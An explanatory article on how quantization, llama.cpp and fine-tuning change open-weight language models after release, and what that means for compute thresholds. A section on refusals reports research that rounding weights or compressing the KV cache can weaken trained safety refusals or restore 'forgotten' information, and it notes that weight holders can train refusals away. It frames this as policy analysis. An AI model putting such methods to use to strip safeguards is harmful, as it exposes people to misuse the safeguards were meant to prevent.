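# Post-release optimization of open AI models and its effect on compute thresholds and release decisions

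## What a compute threshold counts, and what can change after weights are published

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are families of open-weight language models, and Stable Diffusion is an open-weight image generator. People who download these models often compress the weights, rewrite the software that runs the models, train them further, or use their output to teach smaller models. Post-release optimization refers to changes that make a published model cheaper to run, more capable, or less restricted.

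Governments have tied legal duties to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A compute threshold is the amount above which those duties begin. The developer uses nearly all of this compute before publishing the model, and later changes usually take only a tiny fraction as much. Regulators therefore have to decide whether a threshold should allow for gains from these later changes. Developers face much the same choice when they test a model before publishing it.

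### Weights, training and inference

A trained language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters, and a comparatively short program that combines them with the user's input. Nearly all the parameters are weights, which are multipliers that set how strongly one quantity inside the model affects the next. People in the field use "parameters" and "weights" almost interchangeably. The smallest model in Meta's *LLaMA* paper (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) has 6.7 billion parameters, rounded up to 7 billion in its name, LLaMA 7B.

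Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, a program runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual next token, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Loss is the usual measure of that error. The program makes one adjustment per batch of text, which for LLaMA was a few million tokens. After a trillion tokens or more, the weights hold a good deal of grammar and factual knowledge, and some skill at tasks that nobody programmed in. Developers call this long run over general text pre-training, and any further training on a smaller set of data fine-tuning.

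Inference means running the finished model to produce output, which does not change the weights. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares the compute used for a task to the distance a car has travelled, and the operations a chip can perform per second to the car's speed. One inference request takes far less compute than a training run, but a popular model answers so many requests that their total compute can exceed that of training by several orders of magnitude. A threshold on training compute does not count this later use.

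### The six-operations estimate

The unit of account is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is an addition or multiplication of the kind computers use for numbers with a decimal point. Nobody needs to count these one by one. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a short estimate from the structure of the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error, takes about twice as many. That makes 6 operations per parameter for every token of training text:

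training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For LLaMA 7B, which Meta trained on one trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 6.7 billion parameters × 1 trillion tokens, or about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula leaves out a term that grows with the length of text the model handles at once. In a model as wide as LLaMA 7B, that term reaches a tenth of the main one only at passages of about 4,900 tokens, so leaving it out has little effect on the estimate for ordinary training runs.

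Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give it as the product of the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. Touvron and colleagues reported 82,432 chip-hours for LLaMA 7B on Nvidia's A100, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. If the chips achieved half their peak, as the Commission assumes in its worked examples, the total is 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 15 percent above the first estimate, a difference smaller than the 30 percent error the Commission allows.

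Because the formula multiplies parameters by training tokens, very different models can have the same training compute. The Commission's annex lists one language model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, and another with 2.6 billion parameters and about 10 trillion tokens. Their training compute is nearly equal, at 1.3 and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, but the larger model needs more than four times the memory for its weights if both use the same number format. Training compute is therefore a poor guide to the machine a user needs. Earlier research had recommended about 200 billion tokens for a model of 10 billion parameters, but Touvron and colleagues trained their 7B model on five times as many, accepting a more expensive training run to get a small model that would be cheap to run.

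### Why regulators chose training compute

Compute thresholds are attractive mainly because training compute roughly tracks a model's ability. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss, a statistical measure of a model's prediction error, falls along a smooth curve as compute rises, provided the developer also enlarges the model and the data sensibly. With the exponent they measured, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. But practical skills can improve unevenly as loss falls. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and that performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

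Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Because these correlations are imperfect, they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve closer examination. How well it still does that is disputed. Their defense of it is mainly practical. Developers can estimate compute before training from the planned size of the model and data set, early enough for a regulator to ask for precautions, whereas capability tests have to wait until there is a model to test.

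Outsiders can also check the figure, up to a point. Heim and Koessler note that a company renting out chips can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates training compute from public details, and by about mid-2025 it had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Where a developer discloses too little, the group estimates compute from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. Those estimates are good enough to rank models but too imprecise to show whether a model near a legal threshold has crossed it. Open weights make estimation easier because anyone can count the parameters in the file, but outsiders still depend on the developer for the number of training tokens. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators rely on company-reported figures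 and have not set up any independent technical means of verifying them.

Two thresholds recur in the policy debate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26, but President Trump later revoked the order. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing alone costs about $7 million at the lower threshold and $70 million at the higher. The table compares some models with the lower threshold. The LLaMA figures are calculated with the formula above, and the other two are Epoch AI's estimates.

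| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 4.0 × 10^22 | 1/250 |
| LLaMA 33B | 2.7 × 10^23 | 1/37 |
| LLaMA 65B | 5.5 × 10^23 | 1/18 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 times |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46 times |

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10^26 FLOP. Open-weight models have stayed below that level. As late as May 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) described Llama 3.1-405B as the largest published open-source model by training compute.

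### What publication makes permanent

A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own servers, so it can quickly add a filter, suspend a customer or withdraw the model. It permanently loses that control once it publishes the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer cannot roll back all copies of a downloadable model, because even if it deletes the original file, other people may have stored it or put it on another site. The developer can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and companies that have built products on the flawed version inherit its flaws.

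The compute figure counts what the developer used to train the model, and most later changes add little to it. Compressing the weights or writing faster software for them can be done without any training. Fine-tuning does require training, but according to Heim and Koessler it usually takes around 1 percent of the compute used for pre-training, and it took about 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. For LLaMA 7B, 1 percent is about 820 hours on a single A100, or five weeks, while repeating the original training on that chip would take more than nine years. Anyone who downloads the weights can skip the original training and use those five weeks to add capabilities that the developer left out or deliberately withheld.

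So a model can be well below a threshold, and its compute figure can still be correct after release, while people run it on machines and for purposes that the developer never tested. Whether this matters depends on what has changed.

### Three effects to keep apart

Some changes raise a model's **peak capability**, meaning the hardest tasks it can do when cost is no obstacle, which researchers measure with scores on difficult tests. Other changes lower the **cost and hardware requirement**, meaning the money, memory and computing speed a user needs to run the model usefully, so more people can do what only a few could do before. A third group **removes safeguards**. Developers commonly train a model to refuse certain requests, and a hosting company may add filters on its inputs and outputs. Someone with the weights can run the model without the filters and can often train the refusals away.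 The model then answers requests it used to refuse, though the change may not add any knowledge.

An experiment by Touvron and colleagues shows one of these effects, a gain in measured ability, almost in isolation. They briefly fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on examples of instructions, and its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, rose from 63.4 to 68.9 percent. The model still had 65.2 billion parameters, which fill about 130 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, so it needed the same expensive hardware as before. The gain did not come from removing safeguards, because the original model only predicted text and had not been trained to refuse requests. Meta researchers did this work, but the method required only the weights, some data and modest computing power.

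LLaMA 33B scored 57.8 on the same test, so going from 33B to 65B, which doubled the training compute, added 5.6 points. The brief fine-tuning added almost as much, 5.5 points. Researchers measure such an enhancement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to have the same effect on a given task. Here the factor is about two, and a threshold based on pre-training compute would count none of this gain. The estimate comes from a single experiment on a single test, though, and some of the improvement may come from the model handling the question format better rather than from new abilities.

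The phrase "when cost is no obstacle" matters because a model's ability is easy to confuse with the cost of using it. On a set of school mathematics problems, LLaMA 65B answered 50.9 percent correctly. Taking the most common of 100 answers to each problem raised its score to 69.7 percent, at roughly 100 times the running cost. Making the model 100 times cheaper to run would not change the 69.7 percent. But someone who could previously afford only one answer per problem could now afford 100, and for that person the model would be noticeably better at mathematics.

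Regulators need different responses to these effects. Higher peak capability can make a model dangerous that was not dangerous at release. Lower running costs cannot do that alone, but they increase the number of people who might misuse an ability the model already had. The harm from lost safeguards depends heavily on how capable the underlying model is, and open models have become more capable. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's finding that the best open models trail the best closed ones in cyber capabilities by only four to seven months. Modifications often combine these effects. For example, fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose may unintentionally weaken its refusals.

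### Who the "community" is

Hobbyists, academics, start-ups and large firms all make these changes, although writers on open models usually credit the changes to "the community", which suggests amateurs. Some of the hobbyists write software that thousands of others depend on. Meta first released LLaMA for academics, and start-ups fine-tune published models because they cannot pay for pre-training. Large firms have data centres and full-time engineers, and a few could afford to repeat the original training run. An allowance for later gains will be too small if it is based only on hobbyists with a single graphics card.

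The original developer may also do some of the optimizing. When Alibaba's Qwen team released its Qwen3.5 models in February 2026, smaller versions came with official deployment instructions and compressed variants for people to run on their own machines. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites the release as evidence that meaningful access to open-weight models is not limited to large actors with powerful computers. It adds that models small enough to run locally may fall below the thresholds that trigger the heaviest duties.

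## Quantization: storing the weights in fewer bits

Most compressed copies of open-weight models are made by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Developers have usually published weights as 16-bit numbers, which can take about 65,000 values. Quantizing to 4 bits rounds each weight to one of only 16 values, yet a good 4-bit copy still scores about as well as the original on many tests and takes less than a third of the space. Anyone with the weights can make such a copy in minutes or hours. According to *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026), most users of llama.cpp, a free program for running language models on ordinary computers, run quantized files rather than the originals.

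### Rounding one block by hand

A quantization program works through the weights in small blocks. llama.cpp's basic 4-bit format, Q4_0, uses blocks of 32 weights. For each block, the program chooses one number, called the scale, divides every weight by it, and rounds each result to a whole number from −8 to 7. It stores the scale and the whole numbers, which take 4 bits each. When the model runs, the software multiplies each whole number by the scale to recover an approximate weight.

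For example, if the largest weight in a block of only eight is 0.70, dividing it by 7, the highest whole number available, gives a scale of 0.10.

| Step | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.12 | −0.36 | 0.07 | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.02 | −0.58 | 0.33 |
| Divided by the scale | 1.2 | −3.6 | 0.7 | 7.0 | −2.1 | 0.2 | −5.8 | 3.3 |
| Stored whole number | 1 | −4 | 1 | 7 | −2 | 0 | −6 | 3 |
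| Restored weight | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.60 | 0.30 |

No restored weight is off by more than 0.05, which is half the scale. With 2 bits there are only four whole numbers, −2 to 1, so the scale must rise to 0.70. The restored weights are then 0, −0.70, 0, 0.70, 0, 0, −0.70 and 0, and most of the detail is lost. As a rule of thumb, each bit removed doubles the typical rounding error.

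One unusually large weight can make the rest of its block less accurate. If the fourth weight were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the scale would be 1.0 and six of the other seven weights would round to zero. Smaller blocks limit the error to fewer weights, but they need more scales. A 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" format takes 4.5 bits per weight. The extra space is usually worth it. *The case for 4-bit precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2022) found that cutting the block size from 1,024 to 64 added 0.24 bits per weight and improved accuracy almost as much as adding a whole bit.

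### How much memory the model needs

The memory for the weights follows from two numbers:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

*Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) calls the number of parameters multiplied by the bits per parameter the "total model bits" and notes that the memory needed for inference grows in line with it. The table applies this formula to a 7-billion-parameter model and to two large open-weight models of 2026. Mistral Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, and Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) described it as the largest open-weight model to date.

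| Bits per weight | 7 billion parameters | Mistral Large 4 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 GB | 2,000 GB | 5,600 GB |
| 8 | 7 GB | 1,000 GB | 2,800 GB |
| 4 | 3.5 GB | 500 GB | 1,400 GB |
| 2 | 1.75 GB | 250 GB | 700 GB |

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly every layer contains 896 sub-networks, called experts, and the model picks 16 of them for each token. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters per token. Running only some of the experts saves a great deal of arithmetic but no memory, because the model may pick any of them for the next token.

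The model also needs memory for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the text. *The Quantization Trap* (2026) gives total memory as the weights plus a cache that grows with the length of the text. LLaMA 7B has 32 layers, and each stores two lists of 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, this is about half a megabyte per token, or 1.1 GB at the model's limit of 2,048 tokens. Quantizing the weights does not shrink the cache, so on long texts the cache can take up much of the memory that quantization saved.

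Real model files also mix precisions. A.X K2's developers cut only the model's expert layers from 8 bits to 4. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the minimum memory needed to serve the model fell from 646 GB to 370 GB, a saving of 43 percent rather than half. The average score on eleven tests fell from 78.95 to 78.19.

A smaller file usually makes the model faster as well. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer explain that a graphics chip takes over 100 times longer to fetch a number from memory than to do arithmetic with it, so speed for a single user depends mostly on how many bits the chip has to fetch. Kurt ran an 8-billion-parameter model on a server without graphics chips and measured 2.8 tokens per second at 16 bits, 5.1 with a 4-bit version and 9.9 with the smallest 3-bit version.

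### What better methods add to plain rounding

GPTQ (Frantar et al., 2022) rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining weights as it goes to cancel part of the rounding error. To choose these adjustments, it estimates how each weight affects the layer's output by running a small sample of text through the model. The method reduced models with 175 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits per weight in about four hours of chip time, and one of these models could then run on a single chip.

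Activation-aware weight quantization (AWQ) protects the most influential weights from rounding error. Protecting just the top 1 percent reduces the error substantially, according to *Is Quantization a Deal-breaker?* (2025). AWQ identifies these weights by the size of each layer's inputs, because a larger input magnifies the rounding error in the weight it multiplies. *AWQ* (2023), which introduced the method, describes scaling the important channels before rounding. If the software doubles a weight, rounds it and halves the corresponding input, the layer computes the same product with about half the rounding error, as long as the block's scale stays the same.

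llama.cpp's newer formats, the K-quants, spend bits unevenly. They group 256 weights into a super-block, divide it into smaller groups, and store the groups' scales in few bits too. Some variants also give certain parts of the model more bits than others. The popular Q4_K_M format averages about 4.9 bits per weight over the whole file, judging by the file sizes Kurt reports. Volunteers developed these formats largely through discussion and informal tests on the project's website.

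Quantization-aware training rounds the weights during training, so the model learns to work with rounded values. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the method practitioners turn to when rounding a finished model does too much damage. It takes more resources than the other methods because it needs data and training compute. Moonshot AI used it for Kimi K3 from the fine-tuning stage on and published the result in a 4-bit format. According to *Kimi K3 GGUF*, hudabey's conversion of the model for llama.cpp, 2.72 trillion parameters were already in that format at release. The 16-bit and 8-bit figures for Kimi K3 in the table are therefore hypothetical.

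### Early measurements

In 2022 it was unclear whether a user with limited memory should choose a large model with few bits per weight or a smaller one with more. A model with 60 billion parameters at 4 bits takes the same space as one with 30 billion at 8 bits. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer ran more than 35,000 experiments on models with 19 million to 176 billion parameters, using four tests of language understanding and common sense. For a given total number of bits, accuracy rose as they cut the bits per weight from 16 to 4 and used the saved space for more parameters. At 3 bits the trend reversed, and the largest models in two of the model families scored close to chance.

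Kumar and colleagues examined how the damage depends on training. They trained 465 small models, rounded them afterwards, and fitted this formula to the increase in loss, the measure of prediction error:

extra loss = C × (D^a ÷ N^b) × e^(−P ÷ c)

Here D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters, P is the number of bits after rounding, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The damage grows exponentially as P falls. Because a and b are nearly equal, it also grows with the number of training tokens per parameter, probably because a model trained on more text stores more information in each weight, so rounding does more harm. The formula implies that beyond some point, further training makes the compressed model worse.

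This matters most for small models trained on a lot of text. LLaMA 7B was trained on about 150 tokens per parameter, and Llama 3 8B on around 2,000, according to Kumar and colleagues. Their own models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the formula predicts the direction of the effect in a current model more reliably than its size.

Kurt's measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the heavily trained model, give a rough idea of how large the effect of quantization is. The average covers five tests of mathematics, common sense, instruction-following, general knowledge and truthfulness.

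| Format | File size (GiB) | Average score | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 15.0 | 69.47 | 77.63 |
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 7.9 | 69.41 | 77.48 |
| 5-bit (Q5_0) | 5.2 | 69.92 | 79.08 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 4.6 | 69.15 | 77.41 |
| 3-bit, large variant (Q3_K_L) | 4.0 | 68.78 | 74.07 |
| 3-bit, small variant (Q3_K_S) | 3.4 | 65.49 | 68.31 |

The 4-bit copy lost a third of a point on average. The small 3-bit variant lost four points on average and more than nine in mathematics. Kurt cautions that the 5-bit copy's slight lead over the original may be noise. The gap between the two 3-bit variants shows that the number of bits alone does not determine quality.

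### Reasoning, coding and long texts

The tests in Kurt's study call for short answers, but reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so small errors can build up. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a family of reasoning models built from Qwen and DeepSeek's work, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and programming. With AWQ at 4 bits, the average score fell by 0.8 to 1.9 points. At 3 bits, it fell by 3.2 points for the largest model and 16.6 for the smallest.

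Performance fell by up to four times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found reasoning more sensitive to precision than memorized knowledge. At 3 bits, the models can also write longer answers, which offsets some of the saving. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) traced this to words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which start new lines of reasoning and became more frequent than the tokens that express the mathematics.

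Coding agents, which write a program, run it and try again, seem to keep about the same final scores after quantization. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of four coding models on competition problems. The 4-bit files were about 3.4 times smaller, and none of the models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. But the 7-billion-parameter model mostly solved problems on its first attempt at 16 bits and relied much more on repeated tries at 4 bits.

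A test that allows many mistakes can hide such changes. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) tested agents in simulated customer-service conversations where they had to use a fixed list of software tools. After 4-bit compression, one agent's share of calls to tools not on the list rose from 19.5 to 38.3 percent. Its final score barely changed, because the test allows ten failed calls per conversation and the agent usually recovered. Its performance would probably drop in a real system that allows fewer mistakes. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites work by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit agents lost 1 to 3 percent on planning workflows and using tools but 10 to 15 percent on real-world applications.

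4-bit models had their worst results on long texts. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on nearly 10,000 items, many with inputs longer than 64,000 tokens. The two 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than 1 percent on average, and three 4-bit methods lowered them by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 percent. With the worst of these, a common default in popular software, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 percent on finding facts in long multilingual texts, while Qwen 2.5 72B gained slightly on the same task. Losses grew with input length and were up to five times larger in other languages than in English. It is therefore fair to call 4-bit quantization nearly lossless for short English tasks, but risky to assume the same for other tasks.

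### Where quality collapses

For small models and simple methods, quality falls sharply between 4 and 3 bits. In *Right On Q* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B averaged 67.6 on nine tests at 16 bits, but GPTQ reduced this to 16.1 at 3 bits and 2.5 at 2 bits. With further training on text that the model itself had generated, the averages were 60.8 and 45.2. That training restored easy skills better than hard ones. At 2 bits, the model still solved 79 percent of school mathematics problems, down from 91, but only 10 percent of problems from a difficult competition, down from 42.

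Large models tolerate lower precision, and a user can keep sensitive parts at 16 bits. In August 2026 the volunteer group QuantTrio published *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, which stores the experts at an average of 2.5 bits and leaves the attention layers unchanged. The conversion takes about 40 minutes on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Such a server has 1,128 GB of memory, which is too little for the official release. The compressed model runs on one server because its file takes 899 GiB (about 965 GB), which leaves room for a text of about 728,000 tokens. QuantTrio reports a typical rounding error of 45 percent of a weight's size in the 2-bit layers, compared with 4 percent at 4 bits. It gives no test results, and how much of the model's ability remains is unknown.

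The 4-bit optimum found in 2022 thus depended on the methods of the time. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) calculates that with quantization-aware training, the best use of 8 GB is a larger model at 1 or 2 bits per weight. Someone has to pay for that training, while rounding an existing model's weights costs almost nothing.

### Refusals and other safeguards

Rounding the weights might disturb a model's trained refusals along with its other behavior, but the evidence is mixed. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found that the pattern of internal activity that produces refusals stayed intact after quantization. Pruning, a different kind of compression that deletes weights, did damage it.

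Other researchers have found losses. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites work by Kharinaev and colleagues in which quantized models returned to unsafe behaviour while still predicting ordinary text well. It also cites Zhang and colleagues, who used quantization to recover up to 83 percent of the sensitive information that developers had trained models to forget. Rounding could cause this by erasing the changes made in training. If training to forget had moved the first weight in the worked block from 0.12 to 0.09, both values would be stored as 1. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that models at 3 bits gave biased answers on 6 to 21 percent of the test items on which they had shown no bias before quantization.

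Compressing the KV cache can have a similar effect. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that refusals in some models held up to a certain level of compression and then dropped abruptly. The drop could not be foreseen from perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. In its review of earlier work, *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can make a model refuse less or more, and that moderate 4-bit compression sometimes leaves trustworthiness unchanged or improves it. *Q-realign* (2026) uses the rounding step to restore safe behaviour that fine-tuning had weakened.

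Quantization can therefore weaken safeguards by accident, though it is an unreliable way to remove them deliberately. A developer cannot assume that refusal test results for the original weights also hold for the 4-bit copies most people will run. Testing a few common quantized formats before release would take little effort, although users can always make other formats.

### Does quantization multiply capability?

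Quantization lets the same computer handle harder tasks by fitting a larger model into its memory, though it doesn't make the model itself more capable. Liu and colleagues tested models from one family on a set of programming problems. A 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits scored 35.5 percent, while a 32-billion-parameter model cut to 3 bits scored 51.9 percent and took the same space, about 14.5 GB. At 16 bits the larger model scored 54.9 percent but needed around 64 GB.

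Quantization added 16 points for a user with 15 GB of memory available, but a company that could already run the larger model at full precision would have lost three points by using it. Peak capability therefore did not rise, and the few cases in which a compressed copy beats its original show differences small enough to be noise. The user's gain came from replacing a small model with a larger one that someone had already trained with several times the compute. Quantization mainly lowers the cost and hardware needed to run a model. For example, *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) studied two models with 671 billion and 1 trillion parameters, using public 4-bit copies because of limited memory.

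Users can also use the saved memory for longer reasoning. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) found that for models smaller than about 4 billion parameters at 8 bits, extra memory helps more when it is used for a larger model, while above that size it helps more when it is used for longer reasoning. Either choice lets a person do more with the same machine. Someone with a data centre can give the original model the same extra reasoning time, and Liu and colleagues found that the originals generally benefit more from it.

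The scope for later savings depends on the format in which a model is released. Users could shrink a 16-bit model to less than a third of its size with little loss on most tests. Moonshot AI had already made most of that saving before it published Kimi K3, so compressing the model further means going below 4 bits, where losses grow quickly and good results usually require more training. Even at 2 bits, its weights would fill 700 GB, far beyond an ordinary home computer.

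## C ports and faster kernels: the case of llama.cpp

A compressed model still needs software that can run it. In early 2023, research code for language models was usually written for Nvidia graphics chips, so people with ordinary laptops could do little with downloaded weights. One week after the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked, Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, which could run the model on those laptops. Volunteers later extended it to many other open-weight models.

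### From restricted release to laptop

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) promised access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. A week later, on 3 March, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, according to Future Timeline's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that someone else then proposed adding the link to Meta's own code page. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but defended the release strategy.

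Three months later, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful risk assessment before the release, even though unauthorized wide distribution was a realistic prospect. They also asked how many researchers Meta had approved and what it had done to stop the weights from spreading. LLaMA's history suggests that a developer who sends weights to many outsiders should expect them to become public.

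At first the leaked files were useful mainly to people with expensive graphics cards. The software developer Simon Willison later recalled that Meta's code required PyTorch, a large machine-learning library, and CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. gHacks' *Brace for impact* quotes an early user who needed about 22 GB of graphics memory to load the smallest model.

Gerganov published llama.cpp on the evening of 10 March. In the README, the introductory page of *llama.cpp* (2023), he wrote that the main goal was to run the model in 4-bit form on a MacBook. He also wrote that he had "hacked" it "in an evening" and had no idea whether it worked correctly. Only the 7B model ran, and its text usually became incoherent after 30 or 40 tokens. Gerganov had a head start because he had already written whisper.cpp, a similar port of OpenAI's speech recognition model, and the library underneath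 it.

On 10 March, California time, less than ten hours after Gerganov's first upload, Willison had the 7B model working on a laptop. According to Willison's notes, *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp*, the conversion script shrank a 13 GB file to 3.9 GB. The model correctly gave Neil Armstrong's age and the date of the moon landing, but Willison could not get it to summarize a text, since Meta had not trained it to follow instructions. The next morning Willison ran the 13B model, which Touvron and colleagues had found better than GPT-3 on most tests.

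Willison (2023) wrote in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that he had expected to wait a few more years for this. Over the next two days, other people ran LLaMA 7B on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's circuit board with 4 GB of memory, and on a Pixel 6 phone. These were demonstrations more than practical uses, since the Raspberry Pi took about 10 seconds per token and the phone 26. A 100-token reply would have taken about 17 minutes on the Raspberry Pi and 43 minutes on the phone.

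### What the port does

A port is a version of a program for a different language or machine. Gerganov rewrote the inference part of Meta's code in C and C++, without outside libraries. Inference needs far less code than training because it has no backward pass. In April 2023 the project still had only a few thousand lines. A user could download the source and compile it with one command.

Most of the running time goes into kernels, which are low-level routines that each do one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying a block of weights by the layer's inputs and adding up the results. Modern processors have instructions that apply one operation to several numbers at once, called NEON on Apple's and other ARM chips and AVX on Intel's and AMD's. Gerganov wrote kernels that use these instructions directly. His kernels also unpack the 4-bit weights inside the processor just before multiplying,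 so the computer never has to keep a 16-bit copy in memory.

The first version of llama.cpp copied a model's weights from the operating system's file cache into its own memory, so they could take up space twice. With memory mapping, the program uses the cached copy directly. Justine Tunney (2023), one of the volunteers who built this feature, reported that LLaMA then loaded 100 times faster with half as much memory. A first attempt that still copied the data had saved only 18 percent. To avoid the copying, the volunteers changed the file format so that the weights are arranged on disk exactly as they are in memory, and users had to convert their files.

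The factor of 100 applies only to loading. Tunney (2024) later wrote that memory mapping "did little to improve evaluation speed", the speed at which the model processes text. Tunney added that Gerganov's arithmetic code was so good that beating it took another year.

llama.cpp can also split a model between the graphics card and the main processor. The card holds as many layers as fit in its memory, the processor handles the others, and only a small set of intermediate results passes between them. People can then run models that are too large for their card, though the part in ordinary memory slows everything down.

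### How fast a machine can generate text

A model generates text one token at a time, and an ordinary model needs nearly all its weights for each one. For a single user, fetching the weights takes much longer than the arithmetic, so memory sets an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes memory can deliver per second. In August, Willison (2023) quoted an explanation that compares Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip, with Apple's M2 laptop chip. The A100 can do about 200 times as much arithmetic but has only about 20 times the bandwidth (1,935 GB per second against 100). For one user, speed depends mainly on bandwidth, so the laptop is only about 20 times slower.

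The first 4-bit file of LLaMA 7B takes about 4.2 GB, so an M2 laptop with a memory bandwidth of 100 GB/s can generate at most 24 tokens per second (100 ÷ 4.2). At 16 bits the limit would be about 7. The table gives limits for this file and for a model with 27 billion parameters at 4.9 bits each, which takes 16.5 GB. The bandwidths of the M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, and the RTX 5090, a gaming card, come from their makers' specifications.

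| Chip | Bandwidth (GB per second) | LLaMA 7B, limit in tokens per second | 27B model, limit in tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M2 laptop | 100 | 24 | 6 |
| Apple M2 Ultra desktop | 800 | 190 | 48 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming card | 1,792 | 427 | 109 |
| Nvidia A100 data-centre chip | 1,935 | 461 | 117 |

The gaming card comes within 8 percent of the data-centre chip if the model fits in the card's 32 GB. Real speeds are lower than these limits. Gerganov's first run took 54.5 milliseconds per token, or 18 tokens per second, so the laptop was reading about 77 GB of weights per second. Willison passed on a similar figure that month, 16 tokens per second for another 7-billion-parameter model on an M1 Pro laptop.

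The same formula can be used to estimate how much a model slows down when it is split between a graphics card and ordinary desktop memory. LLaMA 65B takes up about 41 GB at 4 bits. If 30 GB is on an RTX 5090 and 11 GB is in desktop memory with a bandwidth of 90 GB per second, the card takes 17 milliseconds per token for its part and the processor takes 122 for the rest. The layers run one after another, so each token takes 139 milliseconds, which gives about 7 tokens per second. Almost nine-tenths of that time is spent on the quarter of the model in desktop memory.

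Long texts lower the limit further, because the chip also has to read the KV cache of earlier tokens. At LLaMA 7B's maximum text length, the 1.1 GB cache cuts the laptop's limit from 24 to 19 tokens per second.

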